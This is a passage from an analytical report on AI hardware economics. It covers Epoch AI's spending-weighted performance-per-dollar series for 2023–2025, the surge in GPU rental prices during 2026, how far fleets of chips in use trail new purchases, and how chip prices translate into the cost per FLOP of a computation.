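|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.63 | 0.76 | – | – |
| H100/H200 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
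| GB200 | – | – | 1.76 | 15.51 |
| GB300 | – | – | 2.33 | 32.03 |
| Trainium2 | – | – | 4.38 | 1.34 |
| TPU v6e | – | – | 5.88 | 1.63 |
| Other | 1.28 | 1.19 | 2.42 | 9.00 |
| All chips | 0.92 | 3.78 | 2.32 | 60.12 |

For the first quarter of 2023, the calculation is:

(0.63 × 0.76 + 0.80 × 1.83 + 1.28 × 1.19) / 3.78 = 0.92

The same calculation for the last quarter of 2025 gives 2.32. A simple average of that quarter's six entries is higher, at 2.96, because Trainium2 and the TPU v6e count for a third of it, although they made up only 5% of buyers' spending.

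The two quarters are 2.75 years apart, and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between them, or 40% a year. At that rate a tenfold gain takes 6.8 years, compared with 5.8 years at 49%.

The fitted line gives 49% because it uses all 12 quarters, and the first quarter was unusually high. The line starts at about 0.71, well below the actual 0.92, and ends at about 2.14, slightly below the actual 2.32, so it rises threefold while the actual average rises 2.5-fold. One reason for the high start is that Google's TPUs, which have a low price in the series, made up roughly 15% of spending in early 2023, based on Epoch AI's unit estimates. The average fell to 0.87 in the next quarter as H100 sales grew rapidly. Measuring from that quarter gives growth of 48% a year.

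### Why growth came in spurts

Average performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024 because buyers kept spending most of their money on the H100 and H200. These chips accounted for 86% of spending in the last quarter of 2023 and 70% in the second quarter of 2024. Blackwell's share then rose from 20% at the end of 2024 to 72% in the third quarter of 2025. Average performance per dollar rose 2.2-fold in the year to that quarter.

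The average rose by only 2.5% in the final quarter of 2025, when most buyers had already switched. If they had spent all their GB200 money on GB300s instead, the average would have been 6% higher. Another large jump probably won't come until Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter. The 12 quarters include only one big change of generation, so they are weak evidence for how often such jumps happen.

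The average can also rise when a poor-value chip leaves the market. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet US export limits for China, and it offered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. In the first quarter of 2025, it accounted for more than 10% of spending and lowered the average from 1.75 to 1.60. The US banned its export in April, and by the last quarter it had disappeared from the data, which raised the average without making any other chip cheaper or faster.

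The GB300's high figure depends on 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI counts a GB300 as about 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed, the same as a GB200, although the GB300 costs about $43,000 and the GB200 about $37,000. The GB300's performance per dollar is then about 1.5 instead of 2.33. Changing only this chip's figure lowers the average for the last quarter from 2.32 to 1.90, and the fitted growth from 49% to about 40% a year. A full 8-bit series would also change the figures for some older chips, but a developer who cannot use 4-bit numbers probably gained less than 49% a year.

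Peak speed can also understate progress. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the peak computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold.

### A release-price series with weights

For nearly every chip, Epoch AI uses a single price, its estimate of what buyers paid when the chip started shipping in volume. The exception is the combined H100 and H200 line, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The series therefore tracks release prices weighted by spending, and it misses later discounts on other chips and any markups during a shortage. The A100's performance per dollar rises from 0.63 to 0.65 during 2023, but only because of the inflation adjustment.

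In an earlier study of Nvidia chips in datacenters, Epoch AI assumed that prices fall 30% a year after release, because A100s and H100s appeared to sell for about half their original price after two years. In the 2026 series, the H100's price falls only about 7% a year.

If the H100's price had fallen 30% a year from $30,000, with spending unchanged, chips bought in 2024 would have offered 45% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, instead of the 23% that Epoch AI reports. The gain from 2024 to 2025 would have been 68% instead of 91%. The gain over both years would have been 2.43-fold instead of 2.35-fold, a small change because H100s and H200s made up less than 10% of spending in 2025. Unrecorded discounts on the H100 could therefore make the flat period look flatter and the Blackwell jump look sharper without changing the overall trend much.

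The slower price decline is more plausible for chips that Nvidia sold new. Nvidia's chief executive said that 4 million H100s and H200s had brought in $100 billion by October 2025, excluding China. That is an average of $25,000 each, which makes a fall to $14,700 by 2025 unlikely.

### Chips that Google and Amazon buy at cost

Epoch AI prices Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 at what each company pays its suppliers. It estimates that a TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100, of which $1,600 to $1,900 is the cost of making it and most of the rest is profit for Google's supplier, Broadcom. A Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. Nvidia's company-wide profit is about 75% of its prices.

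In the 2026 series, the TPU v6e offers 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as the GB200. Epoch AI estimates that the B200, the GPU inside the GB200, costs about $6,400 to make. If both chips were priced at what they cost to make, the TPU would offer only about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar. The TPU's lower price still saves Google money.

Procurement prices raise the average, but they don't necessarily make it grow faster. The average for Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 alone rose from 0.75 in the first quarter of 2023 to 2.13 in the last quarter of 2025. It grew 46% a year, compared with 40% for all chips, because chips priced at procurement cost had already raised the all-chip average in early 2023.

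Epoch AI plans to switch soon to the average price that all TPU buyers pay, because Google and Broadcom have begun selling the chips to outside customers. If those customers pay more than Google does, the TPU's measured performance per dollar will fall even though the chip is the same. The change could matter more than it would have in 2025 because, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

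### How far the chips in use trail behind

New chips join a stock of older ones that deliver less computing power for the money. Economists call this the vintage effect, which Gittleman, ten Raa and Wolff describe as new capital being more productive than old capital per inflation-adjusted dollar.

Epoch AI's series covers chips sold in each quarter, not all the chips in use. The calculation below uses the same data to estimate how far the whole fleet trails new purchases, but it is not Epoch AI's own.

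Suppose spending grows at a continuous rate *g*, performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate *r*, and nobody retires a chip. A continuous rate of 0.40 means that a quantity grows by a factor of e^0.40, or 1.49, each year. If buyers now spend *S* a year and get performance *p* per dollar, then *t* years ago they spent *S*e^(−*gt*) a year and got *p*e^(−*rt*) per dollar. Adding up all past purchases gives:

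total spending = *S* / *g*

total performance = *S* × *p* / (*g* + *r*)

fleet average = *p* × *g* / (*g* + *r*)

The fleet average is always the same fraction of what new purchases deliver, so the two improve at the same rate. The fleet trails by the time that new purchases took to improve by that much:

lag = ln((*g* + *r*) / *g*) / *r*

Quarterly spending rose from $15.5 billion at the end of 2023 to $60.1 billion at the end of 2025, so *g* is about 0.68. The fitted growth of 49% a year makes *r* about 0.40. The fleet then delivers 0.68 / 1.08, or 63%, of what new purchases deliver per dollar, and lags them by about 1.2 years. The lag is short because spending grows so fast that half of all the money ever spent on chips was spent in roughly the past year.

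Slower growth in spending would make the lag longer. Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the rates above imply 2.9-fold. If performance per dollar still grows at 0.40, 2.5-fold growth implies that *g* is only about 0.52. The fraction is then 0.56 and the lag 1.4 years.

The fleet average divides performance by what owners originally paid, not by active prices, so it stays the same if the resale price of an A100 halves. It is useful for estimating a company's computing power from its total past spending, but the average for new purchases is a better guide to what its next billion dollars will buy.

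### When the fraction changes

The formula assumes steady growth, but the series jumped suddenly. The table compares each quarter's purchases with everything bought since the start of 2023, in the same units as before.

| Quarter | New purchases | All purchases since 2023 | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 1.46 | 0.65 |
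| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 1.61 | 0.69 |

The fraction was close to 1 in mid-2024, because nearly everyone had been buying chips of similar value. It fell when Blackwell arrived and new purchases became better value than the fleet average. In the last quarter of 2025 it rose slightly, because the average over all purchases improved by 10% and new purchases by only 2.5%. A fleet's average can therefore keep improving for some time after new chips stop getting better value. At the end of 2025 the fleet average was about nine months behind new purchases, less than the steady-growth formula predicts. These figures leave out chips sold before 2023. Including them would lower the fleet average, especially in the earlier quarters.

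A slump in spending would slow the fleet's improvement. If spending suddenly halved and stayed at that level for a year, while performance per dollar of new chips kept growing 49% a year, the fleet would improve by only 24% that year, and the fraction would drop from 0.63 to 0.52. If spending stopped altogether, the fleet wouldn't improve at all, and the fraction would drop to 0.42.

Retiring old chips raises the fleet average because the oldest chips delivered the least per dollar. The fraction is 0.65 if owners retire every chip after five years and 0.70 if they retire every chip after three. The fleet still improves as fast as new purchases if the retirement age stays the same. If owners start keeping chips longer, the fleet improves more slowly for a while.

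The typical retirement age of a GPU is uncertain. In its study of Nvidia's fleet, Epoch AI cites failure rates of about one per GPU every 2.9 years in a cluster of older GPUs and about one every nine years for H100s, though many of those failures may not have been permanent. Epoch AI assumed an average life of five years, but found that assuming three or nine years barely changed its estimate of the growth in total computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that GPUs remain useful for much longer than many people claim. Demand for old chips supports this view. PC Gamer quotes a co-founder of CoreWeave, a GPU rental company, as saying that the company's prices for A100-generation chips rose during 2025.

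Chips also take time to install, so the chips in use trail new purchases by more than all the chips sold so far do. Epoch AI's study of Nvidia's fleet assumed three months between sale and first use. That delay increases the lag from about 1.2 years to 1.4, and lowers performance per dollar from 0.63 to 0.57 times that of new purchases.

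## What renting a GPU has cost from 2023 to 2026

Owners of datacenter GPUs rarely publish resale prices, so rental prices are the closest substitute for active prices for these chips. But rents probably swing more than resale prices, because the price of a used H100 reflects what buyers expect it to earn over its remaining life. If buyers expect a shortage to end within a year, the shortage can double the rent while adding much less to the resale price.

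### On-demand, spot and contract rental

A customer who rents on demand pays a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. Spot rental, in the narrow sense, is capacity that the provider can take back at short notice, which some price lists call interruptible. Investors also use "spot" for any short-term rental at the current price. Under a contract, the customer commits to paying for a fixed period.

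Most GPU rental spending is on contracts of six months or longer, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Startups and smaller AI companies mostly sign contracts for one to three years, while the largest AI labs sign for four or five years, often renting 24,000 to 48,000 of the newest chips at once.

On-demand providers keep the same price until they have too many idle chips or none left, so a chart of on-demand prices has long flat stretches and sudden jumps. For weeks, the only sign of rising demand may be that no chips are available to rent.

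Renting GPUs costs much more on short contracts than on long ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares deals by yearly revenue per megawatt of datacenter capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt. Three-year contracts at IREN, another GPU rental company, bring in over $20 million, and five-year contracts at several companies bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million.

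### Why the indexes disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour on 16 October. The median advertised on-demand price that week was $3.53, or 29% higher.

The $2.74 index gives larger rentals more weight and covers only neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out GPUs. The $3.53 median comes from 36 advertised prices at 34 providers and gives small providers as much weight as large ones. Some of those prices may be ones nobody paid.

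Neither figure is a contract price. SemiAnalysis tracks contract prices by surveying more than 100 renters and providers every month and checking the answers against real deals, some of which it arranged itself. The survey covers contracts that no website lists, but outsiders can't verify its results. SemiAnalysis also sells its full price data to investors and helps AI labs find GPUs, so it has a commercial interest in the market it measures.

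Providers also charge very different prices for the same chip. Tunguz (2026), a venture capital investor, reports that the spread in B200 prices was small in September 2025 but had more than doubled by April 2026. Some providers still charged little more for the B200 than for the older H200. In early March, the B200 index of Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, stood at $2.31 an hour. Within weeks, SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s.

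Financial companies want a standard price for GPU time so that investors can trade it much as they trade oil. Wong and Graham (2026), in *The GPU compute index race begins*, report that major exchanges have formed partnerships with rival index companies for this purpose. According to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, S&P Global's Platts division, which publishes benchmark commodity prices, launched 16 daily GPU prices on 1 December. They cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300, both on demand and interruptible. Platts quotes each price per hour and per million output tokens (words or parts of words).

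### The fall to $1.70 and the rise after it

H100s were scarce in 2023 and rents were high. Rents fell as more chips arrived, and providers with spare ones undercut each other to earn what they could before newer GPUs came out. By October 2025 a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour.

The one-year price then rose 38% from that low in five months, passing $2 in late January 2026 and reaching $2.35 by March. SemiAnalysis expected it to rise another 15% to 20% by the end of March, to between $2.70 and $2.82. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

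Short-term H100 prices were higher in the autumn, though they are not directly comparable with one-year contracts. The H100 price on Ornn's index rose 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28 on 7 September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). It had swung between the mid-$2 range and the $3 range within those 30 days, so a single reading is not very informative. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 on 28 November but doesn't name the index it used.

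Rental prices for newer chips rose much more. Tunguz reports that the B200 went from $2.31 to $4.95 on Ornn's index between early March and late April. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report, gives a price of $8.92 on the same index by early December, 3.9 times the March price.

Nebius also raised its posted on-demand prices by 17% to 21% on 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. An H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, an H200 from $4.50 to $5.40, a B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 and a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50.

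The table puts the readings side by side, in dollars per GPU-hour. Only rows from the same source are comparable over time.

| Date | Kind of price | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | 1.70 | – | – | – |
| March 2026 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | 2.35 | – | – | – |
| Early March 2026 | Ornn index, from Tunguz | – | – | 2.31 | – |
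| Late April 2026 | Ornn index, from Tunguz | – | 3.15 | 4.95 | – |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn index, from 정 | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 | – |
| 1 October 2026 | Nebius on-demand, from 钛媒体 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals, from EconoTimes | 2.74 | – | – | – |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied price, from EconoTimes | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 | 10.85 |
| Early December 2026 | Ornn index, from 中财网 | – | – | 8.92 | – |

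### Why rents rose

Demand for AI agents is the most visible cause, according to SemiAnalysis. An agent works through a task in many steps, often alongside other agents, so it uses far more compute than a chatbot answering one question. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about three months later. Image and video generators also added to demand, as did open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented GPUs.

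Memory became expensive at the same time. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised prices by much more than their parts costs had risen. Some rental companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they expected lower returns, which left customers with fewer GPUs to rent. Nebius's October price list fits this account, since its charge for ordinary server memory rose 41%, about twice the percentage increase for any of its GPUs.

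By March, few GPUs were left to rent, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. AI labs were renewing leases on their old clusters while they waited for new ones, so those chips did not return to the market. Rental companies that saw prices rising hurried to order more hardware, which made it scarcer.

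Tunguz also links jumps in the B200's price to the release of new AI models, some of which need the B200's larger memory. The timing is weak evidence, because AI companies release major models so often that almost any price jump will fall close to a release.

Token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose, according to data from the index company Silicon Data and the payments company Ramp in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Higher prices for AI services therefore did not cause the rise in rents. The gap was especially wide in the autumn, with B200 rents rising 48% from late August to late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49% (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). AI companies must have sold many more tokens, got more tokens out of each GPU-hour or accepted lower profits.

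SemiAnalysis thinks demand for rented GPUs is inelastic for now, meaning that renters would keep using as many GPU-hours after a price rise. It argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. But Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the businesses using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest, because they now use cheap models for much of the work.

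### How long GPUs keep their value

Until late 2025, most people in the market expected H100 and H200 rents to fall considerably as Blackwell chips became more common, because Blackwell does the same work at a much lower cost. Financial analysts criticised rental companies for spreading the cost of a GPU over six years. In 2025 the short seller Michael Burry similarly argued that the largest technology companies were overestimating how long their chips would last, which lowers each year's expense and inflates profits.

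Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to such doubts in 2026 by calling the company's chips durable, productive assets that renters want. Huang has a commercial interest in this claim, but rental prices support it. Renting an H100 cost more in September 2026, four years after its release, than it had a month earlier. Ornn commented that under a normal depreciation model, the H100 would be losing value.

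Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* offers a reason old GPUs stay useful. The paper compares eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones, which customers can use only through their makers' services. For a given level of ability, the cheapest open-weight model does a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed one. Running it on rented GPUs costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the GPUs are never idle. Customers who run open-weight models this way have a reason to rent older chips. Ornn runs a market in GPU time, so it benefits when people think of GPUs as lasting assets.

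Tunguz instead took the same index as a sign that older chips were losing value, because the B200's premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 an hour in November 2025 to $1.80 in late April 2026. Older chips did lose value compared with the B200, but the H200's rent in dollars kept rising, from $3.15 an hour in April to $4.56 in September.

The H100 shows the difference even more clearly. Its rent fell from 49% of the B200's on 7 September to 31% on 28 November, but in dollars it fell only from $3.28 to $2.95. Burry's argument is about whether a chip earns enough dollars to justify its value in the accounts, so the B200's rent isn't relevant to it.

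The steep fall in H100 rental prices that analysts predicted did not happen in 2026. But a shortage props up rental prices for old GPUs, and the oldest H100s will not be six years old until 2028. SemiAnalysis describes four-year H100 renewals that run until 2028, so at least some customers expect to have a use for H100s until then.

### Rent per FLOP/s across generations

On 23 October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.88 an hour and a B200 for $6.45. In FP16 without sparsity, the H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s. The B200 reaches 2,250 trillion in an ordinary eight-GPU server. The hourly price of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s was therefore:

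H100: $2.88 / 0.99 = $2.91

B200: $6.45 / 2.25 = $2.87

The two are almost equal. (In GB200 systems, which run the B200 faster, its peak is 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. At the same rent, that would make it 11% cheaper per FLOP/s than the H100.)

A rental market tends to bring these prices closer together. If the B200 had rented for $5, a customer whose program ran equally well on the H100 and the B200 would have paid 24% less per FLOP/s by choosing the B200. Customers would have switched, raising the B200's rent and lowering the H100's until both cost the same per FLOP/s.

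Renters paid about the same per FLOP/s for a GB200 as for an H100, but the GB200 was much cheaper per FLOP/s to buy. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices of $26,000 for an H100 and about $37,000 for a GB200, the GB200 cost about 1.4 times as much and brought in 2.2 times the rent. Its owner therefore collected roughly 57% more rent per dollar of purchase price, before electricity and other costs. Server makers raised prices in 2026, so the advantage was probably smaller for recent buyers, but most of the GB200's better price-performance still went to owners rather than renters.

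Owners can keep that gain only while new chips are scarce. If a B200 earns far more than it costs, companies will buy more of them, and the extra supply will push down rents for the B200 and then for older chips that compete with it. The market came close to this in November 2025, when a surge in supply brought the B200's rent to within $0.28 of the H200's. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so renters could get more than twice the FP16 speed by paying slightly more for a B200.

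The next table repeats the calculation for other dates in 2026. It shows the hourly price of 1,000 trillion FP16 FLOP/s, taking the B200's speed as 2,250 trillion FP16 FLOP/s.

| Date and source | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September, Ornn index | $3.31 | $4.61 | $3.00 |
| 1 October, Nebius on-demand | $4.55 | $5.45 | $3.78 |
| 23 October | $2.91 | – | $2.87 |
| 28 November, implied price | $2.98 | $6.95 | $4.23 |

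The close match on 23 October was partly luck. Per FLOP/s, the B200 was 9% cheaper than the H100 in early September and 42% more expensive in late November. Some of the November premium may reflect the B200's 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. The B200 does at least 4.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the H100 does 8-bit ones, so for a developer who can use 4-bit numbers, it was still cheaper per operation at 3.2 times the rent.

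The H200 fits the theory worst. It does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but it has more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. In September it rented for 39% more than the H100, about what a customer limited by memory bandwidth would be willing to pay. By late November it rented for 133% more, which bandwidth alone can't explain. Customers may also have been paying for the larger memory, which can hold bigger models, and H200s may have been hard to find that month.

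### A cycle or a break in the trend

In 2026, newer chips continued to offer more performance per dollar at release prices, but renting the same chip became more expensive. FP32 speed per dollar has risen by about 30% a year over the long run, so the 38% rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts offset about 15 months of gains. The B200's 3.9-fold price rise on Ornn's index would offset about five years, although it started from an unusually low price after the surge in supply.

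Earlier shortages ended. The cryptocurrency boom of 2017 passed, and the H100 shortage of 2023 and 2024 gave way to rents of $1.70. Companies that signed five-year contracts seem to have expected the same again. Suppose a five-year price is simply the average of the short-term prices that both sides expect, and that these fall at a continuous rate *r*. Then:

five-year price / short-term price today = (1 − e^(−5*r*)) / 5*r*

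In the comparison by Cape Fear Advisors, this ratio runs from 0.24 to 0.47, so the formula gives expected falls of 56% to 30% a year. People probably expected smaller falls than this, because an owner will accept a lower price in return for five years of guaranteed income, and some of the contracts may predate the rise. But an owner who was sure that rents would keep climbing would not lock in half the current price for five years.

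In November, there were signs that rental prices had started to fall. Parekh reports that SpaceX, which rents out chips in its AI datacenters, cut its price for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. On Ornn's index, the B300's rental price had fallen 24% since mid-October and the B200's about 9% since early November. SemiAnalysis, which had predicted further rises in the spring, told clients that it saw signs of "a broader pricing cooldown".

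The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the same weeks. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, also from The Information, cites brokers who said that some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to pass them on. New US rules may free up more chips by stopping Chinese AI companies from using advanced GPUs in Southeast Asian datacenters. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

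The fall was small compared with the rise before it. In early December the B200 was still 40% more expensive on Ornn's index than three months earlier. 中财网 describes the November dip as a one-off response to the new rules. At those rents, an owner recovers the cost of the chip in about nine months. A chip that is never idle earns about $58,600 in nine months at $8.92 an hour, so that estimate allows for some costs beyond the purchase price of roughly $37,000.

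A cycle is the more likely explanation, because returns that high attract new supply and chip makers are still improving price-performance. A lasting break would require demand to grow faster than suppliers can add capacity, year after year. That is possible if AI agents keep taking on more valuable work, but the H100's price has shown no clear upward trend since September.

Even if this is a cycle, rents may take a long time to fall. A new GPU lowers rents only once it is running, and 中财网 warns that chip makers may deliver more chips than datacenters can install. According to 吳, 451 Research estimates that the world needs more than 60 gigawatts of additional datacenter capacity by the end of 2030 to run the GPU servers due to ship. If that capacity arrives late, rents could stay high even as the price of unsold chips falls.

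## From the price of a chip to the price of a computation

A training run needs a total number of FLOP, while price-performance measures FLOP/s per dollar of equipment. This formula converts one into the other:

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of use) / (chip price × overhead factor)

The overhead factor covers servers, networking, buildings and power. A factor of 1 counts the chip alone.

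Take an H100 at Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000, with a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. Suppose it runs at 40% utilisation for four years without a break, which is 126 million seconds:

(990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10^8) / 26,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

The assumed 40% utilisation is near the middle of the 20% to 70% range that Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study gives for AI training. The figure depends on the size of the model and how developers split it across chips. At 20% the H100 delivers 9.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and at 70% it delivers 3.4 × 10^18. Utilisation covers only the time a chip is working, so idle time is counted separately, as fewer seconds of use.

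### Why renting gives a third as much

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis put a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour. At the same utilisation, a renter gets:

(990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) / 2.35 ≈ 6.1 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

That is about a third of the figure for the chip alone, because the chip's price spread over four years comes to only $0.74 an hour. The table gives a rough estimate of where the rest of the rent goes (amounts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

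| Cost | Dollars per hour | FLOP per dollar, counting this cost and those above |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.74 | 1.9 × 10^18 |
| Rest of the server | 0.47 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Networking between servers | 0.28 | 9.5 × 10^17 |
| Interest at 8% | 0.31 | 7.9 × 10^17 |
| Electricity | 0.09 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Building and power supply | 0.32 | 6.4 × 10^17 |
| Staff, repairs, idle hours and profit | 0.13 | 6.1 × 10^17 |

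The server and networking costs are based on *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that an Nvidia server costs 1.64 times as much as its GPUs, and that connecting servers into a cluster multiplies the cost by another 1.23. The 8% interest rate is an assumption.

The table uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and adds 14% to power use for cooling and distribution. Both figures come from Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt data centre. An H100 and its share of the server are rated at about 1.3 kilowatts and draw roughly three quarters of that on average.

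The building cost comes from the broker Bernstein, cited in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $35 billion, of which about $15 billion is physical infrastructure. Buildings last longer than servers, so Epoch AI counts 13% of their price as a yearly cost, including interest, compared with 24% for servers.

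Together these costs come to about three times the price of the chip, so the overhead factor is about 3. If the chip lasts only four years, the rent leaves the owner a profit of about $0.13 an hour. If it stood idle for a tenth of that time, the rent wouldn't cover the costs in the table. A fifth year of use would raise the profit to about $0.44 an hour. According to *GPU Useful Life*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gives a lower cost of about $1.40 an hour over five years, which would leave 40% of a $2.35 rent.

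The overhead also slightly slows the fall in the cost of a computation. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, FP32 price-performance improved tenfold every 7 years, while FLOP/s per watt took 10 years to improve as much. Electricity and buildings make up nearly a fifth of the costs before profit, and both depend on power use. If equipment costs per FLOP fall tenfold every 7 years and power-related costs every 10, the total cost per FLOP takes about 7.5 years to fall tenfold.

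### How long a chip lasts

FLOP per dollar of chip price is proportional to the chip's assumed lifetime. In 2023, Epoch AI followed the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in assuming a lifetime of two years, which would halve the H100's figure to 9.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from about 10^18 FLOP per dollar per year. This is an H100's peak output over a year, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, divided by a price of $30,000 to $40,000. The figure leaves out utilisation and overhead. Assuming 40% utilisation and a four-year life gives 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, close to the figure for the chip alone.

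GATE removes 30% of the remaining stock of computing power each year instead of giving chips a fixed lifetime, so the chips a dollar buys deliver the equivalent of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, years of full output. The 30% covers both broken and obsolete chips. But obsolete chips can still do as many FLOP as before, so GATE understates the available computing power if owners keep running their old chips.

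Some estimates of chip lifetimes are much shorter than the accounts of the big technology companies suggest. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites an unnamed Google architect who thinks GPUs under normal AI workloads survive one to two years, or three at most. This is hard to reconcile with the record of older chips. Microsoft retired its V100 servers in September 2025 after about seven and a half years, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a 128-GPU cluster from second-hand V100s and ran it for a year, though they first tested the chips to remove weak ones, and they recommend keeping 10% spare.

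A chip can also stop being profitable while it still works. Fortune (2026) cites an analyst, Brightman, whose figures show an H100 earning a profit of $36,000 in its second year but losing over $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman concludes that AI hardware loses its value in about three years. But that second-year profit requires a rent of more than $4 an hour, so it probably reflects the shortage of 2023 and 2024. H100 rents peaked near $8 an hour in early 2024, according to Barkr. The fall in profit would then be due partly to the chip's age and partly to the end of the shortage.

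The assumed lifetime still matters a good deal when the calculation includes everything else in a data centre. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site full of GB200s costs about $8.5 billion a year. A three-year equipment life would raise this to about $13 billion, and a seven-year life would lower it to $7 billion.

### What a chip costs its owner in a year

Dividing the purchase price by a fixed lifetime ignores what the chip would sell for. As Zhang and colleagues explain, economists instead infer depreciation from the prices of used assets, which reflect both wear and obsolescence. For a chip, those are its active prices:

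yearly cost = interest rate × current value + fall in value over the year + running costs

Suppose a used H100 is worth $20,000, the interest rate is 8%, and electricity and space cost $3,600 a year, as in the earlier table. The next table compares a year in which the chip's resale value halves with one in which it stays the same. The comparison leaves out the rest of the server.

| Resale value after a year | Interest | Fall in value | Running costs | Total per hour | FLOP per dollar |
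|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,600 | $10,000 | $3,600 | $1.74 | 8.2 × 10^17 |
| $20,000 | $1,600 | $0 | $3,600 | $0.59 | 2.4 × 10^18 |

The same chip doing the same work costs its owner about three times as much in the first case.

Both cases have happened. Cao and colleagues paid $215 for a V100 in May 2024, and by March 2026 the price had fallen to $50 to $60, roughly halving each year. The purchase price hardly matters at that point, because running a V100 for a year at its rated power of 300 watts costs about $190 at the electricity price used above, over three times the price of the chip. At peak speed, a V100 also uses more than three times as much electricity per FLOP as an H100.

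Barkr, which values GPUs for lenders, tracks the resale prices of the same models over time. Its index rose 18% between July 2024 and March 2026. If the $20,000 H100 gained value at that pace, the yearly gain would exceed the interest, and the chip would cost its owner about $0.35 an hour. Barkr has also found that GPUs usually lose 30% to 40% of their list price in the first year and then hold their value for two to four years.

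But resale prices are uncertain. Barkr reports $25,000 to $30,000 for a used H100, while Cao and colleagues found them at about $18,500. The gap is even wider for the A100. Barkr reports $10,000 to $15,000, while the 40-gigabyte version was $1,900 in Cao and colleagues' eBay data. Differences in memory and condition explain some of this. Barkr also has an interest in the market looking stable, because it insures its valuations and sells them to companies that lend against GPUs.

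### Why a shortage affects owners and renters differently

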